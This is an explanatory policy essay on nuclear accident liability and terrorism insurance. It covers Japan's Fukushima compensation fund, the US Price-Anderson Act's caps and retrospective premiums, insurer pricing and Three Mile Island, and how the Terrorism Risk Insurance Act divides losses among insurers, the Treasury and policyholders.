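Article 16 of Japan's 1961 compensation act requires the government, with parliament's approval, to give an operator the aid it needs to compensate victims (OECD, 2012), but the act does not set an amount. In 2011 parliament created a fund for this purpose through the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (Government of Japan, 2011). The government supplies the fund with special bonds, which the fund uses to make grants to TEPCO. In return, the government gained a say in how TEPCO was run. Other nuclear utilities had to pay into the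 fund each year. Claims Journal (2011) reported a plan for about ¥5 trillion of bonds and no ceiling on TEPCO's liability. The Japan Times (2023) later reported that the total would reach ¥15.4 trillion.

By mid-2026, the grants and indemnity payments together almost exactly matched what TEPCO had paid out, so in practice the state has advanced nearly all the money. TEPCO and the other utilities are supposed to repay it over time, and Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2016 that TEPCO was doing so in small amounts. The final cost to taxpayers depends on how long repayment takes and who bears the interest. If the utilities pass their payments on, electricity customers will bear much of the cost.

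Victims have done better than they would have under a cap of ¥120 billion with no further help. Strict liability also made it possible to handle a very large number of claims without a trial. TEPCO had made about 3.1 million payments to individuals and 504,000 to businesses by July 2026. A public dispute-resolution centre had received 32,426 cases and closed 31,686, 25,124 of them with a full settlement.

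Some victims are still in court. In September 2026, Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reported that a judge had awarded damages to 103 of 221 plaintiffs. The court held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence, but not the government, because the accident might well have happened even if regulators had acted.

Private companies built reactors in Japan without a cap on their liability, which casts some doubt on the American industry's claim that it needed one. But Article 16 gave Japanese utilities reason to expect a rescue. Unlimited liability did not prevent the Fukushima accident, although one accident can't show whether TEPCO would have been more careless with a cap. After the accident, a government committee considered limiting operators' liability, but it had not reached a decision when Nuclear Engineering International reported on it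 in 2016.

### The challenge to the American cap

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people who lived near two nuclear plants Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued to overturn the American cap. The Act limited total liability for an accident to $560 million.

The plaintiffs won in the district court in 1977. The Environmental Law Reporter summarises the ruling in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977). The judge held that the cap allowed property to be destroyed without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of an accident on a few citizens. He found the damage could be many times the limit. He also thought the Act encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return for the rights it took away.

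The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in 1978, though three justices did not join the main opinion. The Court treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, so the plaintiffs had to show that Congress had acted arbitrarily and irrationally. It accepted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knew how bad an accident could be. But experts thought an accident causing damage above the limit was extremely unlikely, and Congress had committed itself in 1975 to "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public after such an accident.

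The Court also thought that victims received a reasonable exchange for the right to sue for their full losses. Without the Act, a utility or component maker might have run out of money well before paying $560 million, and the first people to win judgments would have taken most of what it had. The Act provided a guaranteed fund, a way to share it fairly and a waiver of defences.

This is a good argument for a guaranteed fund but a weaker one for a cap. Congress could have created the same fund and still let victims sue the operator for losses above it, as Japan does. The plaintiffs similarly argued that a fairer plan could include some of the Act's other benefits. The Court's case for the cap therefore rests on the finding that private firms would not build reactors without one.

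Congress's commitment also did not guarantee any particular sum above the cap. The Court did not decide whether uncompensated victims could seek compensation under the Constitution by claiming that the government had taken their property.

### Do suppliers take less care?

The district court had found that the Act encouraged irresponsibility among both "builders and owners" of nuclear plants. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the liability cap did not weaken the licensing process and that an accident would probably hurt the utility more than anyone else, perhaps bankrupting it. The second reason partly answers the concern about owners, but not the concern about builders and suppliers, who do not lose a reactor when a part fails in someone else's plant.

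Suppose better testing of a valve costs its maker $1 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Testing reduces expected harm by $2 million a year, so it is worth doing. If the law channels all liability to the operator, testing saves the valve maker nothing in damages. Economic channelling gives almost the same result, since the operator's cover pays any judgment against the valve maker.

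But ordinary liability might not lead the valve maker to test either. If it has $2 billion in assets, testing would reduce its own expected loss by only $400,000 a year. It would need more than $5 billion in assets before the threat of a lawsuit made testing worthwhile. Channelling therefore removes little incentive from a small supplier, which couldn't pay a large judgment anyway, and much more from a large reactor manufacturer.

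Defenders of channelling reply that the operator can make suppliers take care. An operator with $6 billion to lose, including its plant, would save $1.2 million a year from the testing and could afford to pay for it. It can inspect parts, choose among suppliers and write penalties into its contracts. The treaties also let it recover damages from a supplier if their contract says so. Trout found that insurers do most to reduce harm when one party is clearly liable, which supports this view because the operator's insurer has a strong reason to check the whole plant.

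This reply assumes that the operator can tell whether a part is safe. It works well for a valve that an engineer can test, but less well for a flaw in a reactor's basic design, which the manufacturer understands better than its customers do. A design flaw may also affect many plants at once. If a contract made the valve maker repay at most $50 million, the maker would save only $10,000 a year from the testing.

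Regulators can fill some of this gap by punishing suppliers directly. In 1988 Congress created civil penalties for the Department of Energy's nuclear contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, while requiring the department to indemnify them. A supplier can face a fine for breaking safety rules even though it will not have to pay accident victims. Regulators can also fine a supplier before any accident, when it still has money to pay. But they have to find the violation first, and they too may know less about a design than the company that made it.

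## How American nuclear accidents would be paid for

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 originally relied on taxpayers for most of the compensation it promised. Private insurers would sell at most $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, and the government agreed to indemnify the operator for the next $500 million. The Supreme Court upheld the resulting $560 million liability cap in 1978. The cap for a large reactor is now about 29 times higher, and insurers and reactor owners would pay all of it. The government has committed no money in advance.

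### From federal money to the owners' money

According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues prepared for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Congress decided in 1965 that the government's share would shrink by a dollar for every dollar of insurance above $60 million. By 1974 insurers were offering $110 million, so the government's share had fallen to $450 million.

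In 1975 Congress added a layer between the insurance and the federal money. If an accident cost more than the site's insurance covered, the owner of every large reactor in the country would pay part of the excess, up to $5 million per reactor. This charge is called a retrospective premium because owners owe nothing until an accident happens. Each new reactor shifted $5 million of the obligation from the government to the owners. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor. Eighty payments of $5 million plus $160 million of insurance came to $560 million, which left no federal share.

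| | Site's insurance | All reactor owners | Federal indemnity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1974 | $110 million | None | $450 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.1 billion | None | $7.3 billion |
| October 2020 | $450 million | $12.9 billion | None | $13.4 billion |
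| February 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | None | $16.3 billion |

Inflation made this handover easier. In 2019 dollars, the $560 million cap was worth about $5 billion in 1957 but less than $1.5 billion in 1982, by which time the owners had replaced the government's promise.

In 1988, Congress raised the maximum charge from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. It chose this figure as a compromise between compensating victims and limiting the burden on the industry, noting that $63 million was less than a third of what a utility would pay in premiums over a reactor's 40-year life. The figure therefore reflected what owners could afford more than what an accident might cost. The NRC has since raised the maximum charge roughly in line with inflation. In 2019 dollars, it was $136 million in 1988 and $131 million in 2019.

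Congress last renewed the Act in 2024, extending it to the end of 2065. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that, for civilian reactors, Congress changed little besides the expiry date. The NRC's staff had suggested an extension of only ten years. Doane (2021), in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress*, explained that a shorter extension would let Congress reconsider the Act as old reactors closed and new designs arrived. An expiry would have affected only new reactors, since existing ones stay protected for as long as they operate. But it was when renewing the Act that Congress created the owners' layer in 1975 and enlarged it in 1988 and 2005. Congress now has no deadline to review the figures for 40 years.

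### Who would pay today

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the current figures. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers will sell. If claims exceed that, the owners of 95 reactors would pay up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total. If claims exceed both amounts, the owners can also owe a 5% surcharge of $7.9 million per reactor, or about $750 million in total. The three sums come to $16.3 billion.

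The table shows how these rules would divide the cost of an accident at one reactor.

| Harm to the public | Site's insurers pay | Each of 95 reactors pays | Time to collect from owners | Left without a payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | – | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $15.8 million | Within a year | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Just over 4 years | Nothing |
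| $40 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | Over 6 years | $23.7 billion |

Collection takes so long because owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate, paying the full $158 million takes 6.4 years, or 6.7 years if the surcharge falls under the same annual limit. All the owners together would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year. The delay also reduces the value of the payments. At 5% interest, seven yearly instalments totalling $165.9 million are worth about $145 million on the day of the first payment.

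The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the owners' layer as containing about $15 billion. Electricity companies would have to pay this from future income, since none of it has been set aside, so the layer's value depends on whether they can pay. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the accounts of selected owners and concluded that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might struggle. The present annual limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range, so the layer looks sound for a single accident. But a severe accident might lead regulators to shut similar reactors, and their owners would then lose income just when they had to pay.

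An accident involving several reactors would strain the owners' finances more. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one site released radiation, as at Fukushima, the owners' layer would apply three times and the cap would be $47.8 billion. Owners would then owe almost $500 million for each reactor in the country. If the annual limit also applies separately to each release, they could owe $74 million per reactor per year, far more than Arceneaux and colleagues thought owners could afford.

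The layer also shrinks when reactors close, because each one that stops participating reduces the money available to compensate future victims by up to $165.9 million. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. The present total of 95 participating reactors includes a closed one in California whose owner still participates.

Sharing the cost equally weakens each company's incentive to prevent accidents at its own plant. In the $10 billion accident, the company responsible pays $100 million for its reactor, while the owners of the other 94 reactors pay $9.4 billion. The company also loses its plant, but it bears only about 1% of the harm to the public in this layer. Equal sharing also gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. Whether that makes reactors safer depends on whether owners can inspect and discipline one another.

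### Above the limit

The federal government no longer provides the top layer of coverage for large commercial reactors, as it did under the Act in 1957, though people often still describe the Act that way. Even the Congressional Research Service writes at one point that the NRC indemnifies reactor owners against damages above the limit. It then explains that paying such damages would require congressional approval, and that the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

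If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the Act requires the President to send Congress an estimate of the damage, suggestions for finding more money and a plan for compensating victims. The NRC must also survey the damage and report on it. Since 1988 the Act's stated goal has been "full and prompt compensation" for all valid claims. But Congress would have to pass a law to pay claims above the cap, and it could decide to pay less or to collect the money from the nuclear industry. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the arrangement as neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee.

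Some plausible accidents would reach this point. Arceneaux and colleagues collected risk studies that plant owners submitted when renewing their licences, and took the most expensive accident from each. The estimated economic costs outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The current tower would easily cover the cheapest of these accidents but leave about $40 billion of the most expensive unpaid. The international fund under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation would add only about $57 million.

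Victims could not claim the rest from their own insurers, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Congress would face strong pressure to help them, and investors in nuclear power may well expect it to do so. Japanese utilities had similar reason to expect a rescue, although their liability was not capped.

### Who still has a federal indemnity

The government does still indemnify some nuclear activities.

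| | Private cover | Federal indemnity | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial reactor | $500 million of insurance, then $15.8 billion from all owners | None | $16.3 billion |
| Plant with six 77-megawatt reactors | Up to $74 million of insurance | $486 million | $560 million |
| University reactor | None required | Up to $500 million, after the first $250,000 | About $500 million |
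| Energy Department contractor | None required | The full amount | $16.6 billion |

The government makes its largest promise of indemnity to the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, including its laboratories and former weapons plants. If one of them causes an accident, the government pays from the first dollar. The 2024 law also raised the limit for contractors' accidents outside the United States from $500 million to $2 billion. The Department of Energy (2023) argues that the indemnity is cost-effective and has no adequate alternative. The contractors do not own these sites or choose their missions, so it is reasonable for the government to bear the risk.

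The rules for small reactors are harder to defend. Owners join the shared layer only if a reactor can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity. NuScale, an American company, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Such a plant could generate 462 megawatts, yet its owner would need at most $74 million of insurance and would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere. After an accident at the plant itself, taxpayers would cover up to $486 million beyond the insurance, so victims would be guaranteed only $560 million in total, the figure Congress chose in 1957.

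The law treats slightly larger reactors differently. It would count six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant as a single reactor, so the owner would owe up to $165.9 million after an accident instead of almost $1 billion. Doane acknowledged that the present requirements could be inadequate if an accident affected several small reactors at once. She thought the NRC could fix this through its own rules, without a new law.

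The federal layer may also return when a large reactor retires. The NRC has been allowing owners to reduce their cover while they dismantle a plant, and its staff proposed letting them leave the shared layer and carry $100 million of insurance. Under the Act's formula, the government would then seem to owe up to $460 million if the site had an accident. This commitment is much smaller than it sounds, because a reactor poses less danger once it stops running.

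### How the insurers pool and price the risk

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of American insurers and reinsurers that share losses, writes all the nuclear liability policies in the United States. In 2020 it had only 56 sites to insure, far too few for the law of large numbers to make losses predictable. The pool instead divides a rare, large loss among companies that earn most of their money from other business.

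Insurers could have absorbed their share of the insured losses from a nuclear accident in 1980. Using figures from that year, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, calculated that one accident could cost ANI at most $460 million, including both liability cover and the separate cover it then sold for plant damage. Foreign reinsurers would have paid half. The remaining $230 million was about 4% of the annual profits of the insurers studied, and well under 1% of their net worth. By comparison, ordinary swings in the insurance market had recently cut many insurers' profits by 40% to 50%.

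On those figures, insurers could have offered considerably more cover without endangering themselves, but their layer of cover has not grown in real terms for more than 60 years. The $60 million they offered at the start was worth about $518 million in 2019 dollars, while the $450 million they offered in 2017 was worth $469 million. Trout points out that ANI's members now pass less of the risk on to reinsurers, which he takes as a sign of growing confidence.

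The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites. A second or third reactor costs less to insure because it shares the site's $500 million in coverage. If there were still 56 sites, ANI would collect about $84 million a year, and a single $500 million payout would use up about six years of premiums.

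ANI charges more for some plants than others. By 1981 its premiums depended mainly on a reactor's size and on the number of people and value of property nearby, and they ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 a year. ANI also inspects sites and adds a surcharge when it finds problems. Trout reports that ANI's engineering ratings agree fairly well with the NRC's assessments and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. This is good evidence that the inspectors can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, which is necessary in Shavell's model for insurance to encourage care. It doesn't show that the surcharges change how owners behave.

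Owners also stood to gain if losses across the whole industry were low. When Chernick and colleagues wrote, ANI set aside part of each premium for losses and, after ten years, refunded whatever it had not used. At the interest rates of the time, though, a dollar due in ten years was worth only 34 cents, so the prospect of a refund probably had little influence on owners.

### Three Mile Island and the cost of the plant itself

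The only major test of the system came on March 28, 1979, when one of the reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, and by then the insurers were ready to pay. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend. Some families returned a total of several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

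The Congressional Research Service gives the total damages as about $71 million, but this includes the cost of handling the claims. Arceneaux and colleagues separate it into $42 million of compensation and $29 million of expenses, so about 40% of the money did not go to victims. The insurers helped quickly with hotel bills and wages, but disputed claims took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

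The accident did not come close to exhausting the site's insurance, which was $140 million at the time according to the NRC. (Arceneaux and colleagues give $160 million, the level to which the requirement rose that year.) Other owners therefore paid nothing. No American accident has ever triggered a retrospective premium, so the owners' layer, which holds 97% of the money, is untested. The insurance layer has worked for small accidents. From 1957 to 2018, ANI paid $522 million over 243 alleged incidents of all kinds, some of them at sites outside the Price-Anderson system.

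Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, more than 20 times what victims received. The plant's property insurance had a limit of $300 million, less than a third of that cost. The shortfall worried the NRC because an owner that runs out of money may leave a damaged reactor in a dangerous state. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating each site after an accident.

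Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by nuclear utilities, sells this cover. NEIL's money protects the plant and its owner. It is not part of the $16.3 billion for the public, although using it to prevent a second release from a wrecked reactor also helps the neighbours.

NEIL began with a different product, which paid for replacement electricity when an accident shut a reactor for a long time. In 1981 its policy for a single reactor paid nothing for the first six months, then up to $156 million over the next two years, or $1.5 million a week. One week's payment was more than the average single-reactor site now pays ANI in a year. A surcharge on a liability premium therefore gives an owner much less reason to be careful than the cost of an outage does.

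As a mutual, NEIL could also demand more money from its members after a bad year, up to five times their annual premium. Chernick and colleagues thought that the utilities' own insurers spent about 15% of premiums on expenses, half the share they assumed for ANI. Members of a mutual don't need to pay outside investors to take on their risk, though they pay more when something goes wrong.

### What premiums implied about the chance of an accident

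Chernick and colleagues were designing a pool to pay for dismantling reactors after accidents, but their study is better known for its estimate of how often a reactor would suffer an accident bad enough to close it. They needed this estimate to design the pool, and they worked it out partly from what insurers charged.

The calculation for liability insurance was roughly as follows. The average premium in 1981 was $380,000 per reactor. Taking off 30% for expenses left $266,000, of which 99% was assumed to be for major accidents. The average cost of such an accident to the insurers was estimated at between $73 million and $92.5 million. Insurers would break even with one major accident every 350 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year) at the higher figure, or one every 277 at the lower.

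They then adjusted for refunds and for the interest that insurers earn before paying claims, and did a similar calculation for property insurance. They concluded that the commercial insurers were charging as if a major accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, with extreme estimates of once in 200 and once in 750. The figures for the utilities' own insurers were much less certain because those insurers could collect more money after a loss. They ranged from once in 64 reactor-years to once in 2,173.

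The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. If insurers had believed this, the average liability premium should have been at most about $12,700, a thirtieth of what they charged. Trout treats the comparison as evidence that insurers can price rare catastrophes well. He cites a 1992 study for the NRC, which found that the accident record up to then fitted the insurers' figure better than the official one.

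This argument is weakened by the fact that insurers set these premiums after Three Mile Island. By then, American reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident, or 416 counting only the larger reactors, so insurers could have estimated one in 400 from the operating record alone. In 1973, Denenberg calculated that premiums implied one large accident in 1,700 reactor-years. That was still about 12 times the later official rate, so insurers do seem to have been more pessimistic even before the accident. But Denenberg looked only at the price of the last million dollars of cover, a method that Chernick and colleagues rejected.

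The two estimates also count different things. A premium that implies one expensive accident in 400 reactor-years doesn't translate directly into a rate of core damage, although Trout describes it that way. A liability insurer can face a large bill without a serious release of radiation, as happened at Three Mile Island. According to the official study, most core melts would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property.

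Premiums may also include payment for putting capital at risk. Suppose ANI's members had kept $160 million in reserve for a nuclear accident and wanted 8% a year on it, the return assumed earlier for catastrophe insurance. That would have cost $12.8 million a year, or about $180,000 for each of some 70 reactors, however unlikely an accident was. Subtracting this from the premium lowers the implied rate to about one in 1,100. Chernick and colleagues doubted that insurers needed much extra payment, because the possible loss was small compared with their net worth. Even after the full deduction, the insurers' rate is 18 times the official one, so the cost of capital can't explain the whole gap.

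Chernick and colleagues wrote that the gap might mean the official estimate was biased, but that it might also have arisen because their own model of premiums left something out or because insurers relied on different information.

The accident was some evidence against the official figure. If cores melted once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melting within 517 reactor-years was about 2.6%. But the study had acknowledged that the true rate could be five times higher, which would raise the chance to 12%.

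Later experience fits the official figure better. The United States has had roughly 100 reactors in service since the early 1980s, or some 4,000 reactor-years over four decades. At one major accident in 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten, but there were none on the scale of Three Mile Island. The official figure implied a 20% chance of even one core melt over the same period. Reactors may have become much safer after 1979, so the insurers could have been right about the reactors of their day, but one in 400 was much too high as a forecast of the next 40 years.

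Premiums have barely fallen despite this good record. ANI charged about $2,400 per $1 million of cover in 1981 and charges about $2,200 today for a site with one reactor. Lower interest rates may explain some of this, since insurers now earn less on premiums while they wait for claims. Even so, a price that mainly reflected the chance of an accident would probably have fallen further.

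## How the American terrorism backstop divides a loss

Until September 2001, a standard commercial insurance policy covered terrorism at no separate charge (Hemenway, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, 2026). The attacks of September 11 cost insurers about $32.5 billion. *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts the cost at about $60 billion in today's dollars, far more than insurers had ever paid for terrorism before.

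### The market after the attacks

Reinsurers, which had paid much of the losses, began to exclude terrorism from their contracts. Insurers then had to exclude it too or carry the whole risk themselves. Workers' compensation, which pays employees for injuries at work, was the main exception, because state laws didn't let insurers leave terrorism out.

Where cover was still available, it could be extremely expensive. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year. The price per million dollars of cover rose from about $167 to $46,000.

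The lack of terrorism insurance after the 2001 attacks mattered beyond the insurance industry because banks often won't lend against a large building unless the owner has insured it. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, a lobby group's case for the programme, cites a White House estimate that delayed construction led to the loss of 300,000 jobs in the 14 months after the attacks. That figure is uncertain because the economy was in recession for part of 2001, and it is hard to tell which projects would have stopped even with insurance.

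Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. Congress intended the programme to last three years, giving private insurers time to gather data and build enough capital to cover terrorism on their own.

### The rules in 2026

The Act requires insurers that sell commercial property or liability cover to offer terrorism cover as well, but according to InsureReinsure, the customer may decline it. The Act doesn't set the price of terrorism cover.

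In return, the Treasury promises to reimburse insurers for part of what they pay after an attack. It charges them nothing in advance for this reinsurance, although several foreign governments charge for similar guarantees. The rules below apply to an attack in 2026.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism. It must have caused more than $5 million of insured losses. |
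| Programme trigger | Certified attacks must cause more than $200 million of insured losses in the calendar year. |
| Deductible | Each insurer bears losses up to 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year. |
| Federal share | The Treasury pays 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible, and the insurer pays 20%. |
| Cap | The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year, including the insurers' share. |
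| Recoupment | Policyholders repay some or all of the federal money, and sometimes more, through a surcharge. |

"Eligible" premiums are those for the types of insurance that the programme covers. These include most commercial property and liability insurance and workers' compensation, but not life, health or home insurance. The Act also excludes several commercial types, including professional liability, medical malpractice and commercial car insurance (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

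Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion of eligible premiums last year and an attack costs it $1 billion in claims. Its deductible is $200 million. It also pays 20% of the remaining $800 million, or $160 million, so it bears $360 million in all and the Treasury pays $640 million. The insurer must pay its customers' claims before it applies to the Treasury for the government's share.

For a large insurer, the deductible matters much more than the trigger. This insurer would get no federal money for a $190 million loss even if the rest of the industry had lost billions.

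Whether industry losses reach the trigger can greatly change what a small insurer pays. Suppose an insurer with $100 million of premiums covers every building damaged in an attack. If its losses are $190 million, the industry total is below the trigger, so the insurer pays everything. If its losses are $210 million, it pays a deductible of $20 million and 20% of the rest, or $58 million in total, which is $132 million less than it would pay for the smaller loss.

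The deductible also depends on an insurer's premiums, not on how much it could lose. This favours captives, which are insurance companies that firms set up to insure themselves. A captive with $5 million of premiums and a $500 million loss would have a deductible of $1 million. It would bear $100.8 million of the loss, and the Treasury would pay $399.2 million. An ordinary insurer with $1 billion of premiums would bear $260 million of the same loss.

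The loss at which federal payments would begin depends on which insurers an attack hits, so nobody can know it in advance. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 testimony to Congress, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, puts the total of all insurers' deductibles at $63 billion. But no single attack would hit every insurer, so the Treasury would probably start paying at a loss well below that figure.

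Above $100 billion, the Treasury stops paying, and insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing more. Congress would then have to decide whether anyone pays the rest, much as it would after a nuclear accident with damages above the Price-Anderson limit. The cap has not changed since 2002, and would now be about $180 billion if it had kept up with inflation.

### What policyholders repay

After an attack, the Act generally requires the Treasury to recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies. Businesses across the country pay the surcharge whether or not they bought terrorism cover.

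The amount the Treasury must collect depends on the aggregate retention amount, which is roughly what Congress expects the private sector to bear. For 2025, this was $53.3 billion or the total insured losses, whichever was lower. The dollar figure follows the average of insurers' deductibles over the previous three years, so it should be somewhat higher for 2026. The Treasury subtracts the losses insurers have already borne from the retention amount and must collect 140% of the difference.

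Suppose the insurer in the example, with its $1 billion loss, was the only one with losses that year. The retention amount is then $1 billion, of which the insurer has borne $360 million and the Treasury has paid $640 million. Policyholders must repay 140% of the Treasury's share, or $896 million, which leaves the Treasury $256 million ahead. Eligible premiums totalled $314.1 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the full amount were collected in one year on premiums of that size, the surcharge would be about 0.29%, or $29 for a business that pays $10,000 for its insurance.

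The backstop divides losses from larger attacks differently. The next table assumes that the affected insurers collected $100 billion of eligible premiums, about a third of the market, and that losses fall on them in proportion to their size. Their deductibles total $20 billion. The table uses the 2025 retention amount.

| Insured losses | Insurers bear | Treasury pays first | Policyholders must repay | Treasury's final position |
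|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | Nothing | No gain or loss |
| $30 billion | $22 billion | $8 billion | $11.2 billion | $3.2 billion gain |
| $60 billion | $28 billion | $32 billion | $35.4 billion | $3.4 billion gain |
| $100 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $24.2 billion | $39.8 billion loss |
| $150 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $24.2 billion | $39.8 billion loss |

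In the last row, no one pays for $50 billion of the losses. On these assumptions, the Treasury collects more than it pays out after any attack that costs between $20 billion and about $63 billion, a range that includes a repeat of September 11. For attacks of that size, the backstop is closer to a loan than a subsidy. If the Treasury waited two years on average for its money, the extra 40% would amount to interest of about 18% a year. However, the insurers get the money and businesses everywhere pay it back.

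Taxpayers subsidise losses from only the largest attacks. Policyholders owe less after a $100 billion attack than after a $60 billion one, because insurers have borne more of the fixed retention amount. The Treasury Secretary can choose to recover the remaining $39.8 billion through a surcharge of up to 3% of premiums. At today's premiums, that would raise at most $9.4 billion a year, so full recovery would take more than four years.

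By contrast, the Treasury must finish collecting the mandatory surcharge by September 2029 for an attack in 2026 or 2027. After a $60 billion attack late in 2027, policyholders would have less than two years to repay $35.4 billion. Even spread over two full years, the surcharge would add about 5.6% to their premiums, and insurers would probably be raising prices at the same time.

The programme could also save the government money on average. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws, expects the House's renewal bill to raise both spending and revenue by several billion dollars and to cut the deficit by more than $1 billion (Congressional Record, 2026). The 140% rule presumably explains most of that. An average like this is little guide to how much the Treasury could lose in one very bad year.

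### Certification

Before any of these payments can begin, the Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security and certify that the attack was an act of terrorism. The attack must have been violent or dangerous, and it must have caused damage in the United States or to certain American property abroad, such as airliners. The attackers must also have been trying to coerce the public or the government. The Treasury Secretary's decision is final, and no court can review it.

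No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack. The best-known test was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, when two bombs near the finish line killed three people and injured more than 260. Police closed the surrounding streets for more than a week. The Treasury never certified the bombing, although President Obama called it an act of terror the day after it happened.

The Treasury probably didn't certify the attack because the losses covered by the Act were too small. Much of the insured cost was medical treatment, and the Act doesn't cover health insurance. Commercial property and liability claims seem to have stayed below the $5 million minimum for certification. Even if the attack had been certified, no federal money would have been due, because losses were far below the $200 million trigger.

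Certification still mattered to shops and restaurants near the finish line. When a business declines terrorism cover, its insurer typically adds an exclusion to its policy, and some exclusions apply only to certified attacks. A business with that kind of exclusion could claim under its ordinary policy without certification, but could have lost its claim if the Treasury had certified the attack. A business that had bought a separate policy for certified attacks only could have claimed on that policy only if the Treasury had certified the attack. The Treasury never announced a decision, so insurers and their customers had to work out which terms applied.

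After a much larger attack, a delay would also mean that insurers had to start paying claims without knowing whether the Treasury would reimburse them. The insurer in the first example could be waiting for $640 million. The law sets no deadline for the decision, and a Secretary might reasonably hesitate while investigators were still looking for a motive. A mass shooting or factory fire can look like terrorism for weeks before it turns out to have been motivated by a personal grudge.

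Buyers can avoid part of this uncertainty with standalone policies, which cover only terrorism and can set their own definition of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, 74% of standalone policies sold in 2024 were eligible for the federal programme, so about a quarter relied entirely on private money.

### Nuclear, biological and cyber attacks

Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks are the most likely to cause enormous losses. The Act does not exclude them, but the Treasury may pay very little after one. It reimburses insurers only for claims they owe, and insurers need only offer terrorism cover on the same terms as their cover for other causes of loss. Commercial property policies generally exclude nuclear contamination, whether from an attack or an accident, and many exclude pollution. An insurer can therefore offer terrorism cover that complies with the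 Act and still owe nothing to the owner of a building that a radioactive bomb has made unusable.

Workers' compensation is again the exception, because insurers generally can't exclude these attacks from it. After a chemical attack on an office tower, the building's owner might get no insurance payout, while the employers' insurers faced thousands of injury claims. The backstop would then help pay the injury claims but not the owner's loss.

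Congress could close this gap by requiring insurers to cover such attacks. But insurers would then have to take on the terrorism risk they least want, and they would still bear a 20% deductible and 20% of losses above it. Some might stop selling commercial insurance in the largest cities. Congress could make this less likely by lowering the deductible for these attacks, but that would increase the federal commitment.

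The statute also says almost nothing about cyberattacks. In 2016 the Treasury clarified that the programme covers cyber liability insurance, then a new category in state regulators' records. A cyberattack still has to meet every other condition, and many would not. For example, a criminal gang that shuts down a hospital network for ransom may do as much harm as a terrorist group, but its motive is money. The policyholder's cover might also be a type of insurance that the Act excludes, such as professional liability.

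Proving who carried out a cyberattack, and why, can take much longer than investigating a bombing. A fault in widely used software can also affect thousands of companies at once, whereas a bomb damages one place. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) modelled such events, including a ransomware attack on an email provider and the sudden cancellation of the digital certificates that computers use to confirm a website's identity. The certificates could also be cancelled by mistake, in which case the terrorism programme would pay nothing.

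The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, argues in a submission to the Treasury (FDD, 2026) that terrorism is probably only a fraction of the cyber risk that companies want to insure. It favours a separate federal programme for cyber losses over extending this one. The point about motive supports that view, since a company with a ruined network needs the money just as much whether the attacker was a terrorist or a thief.

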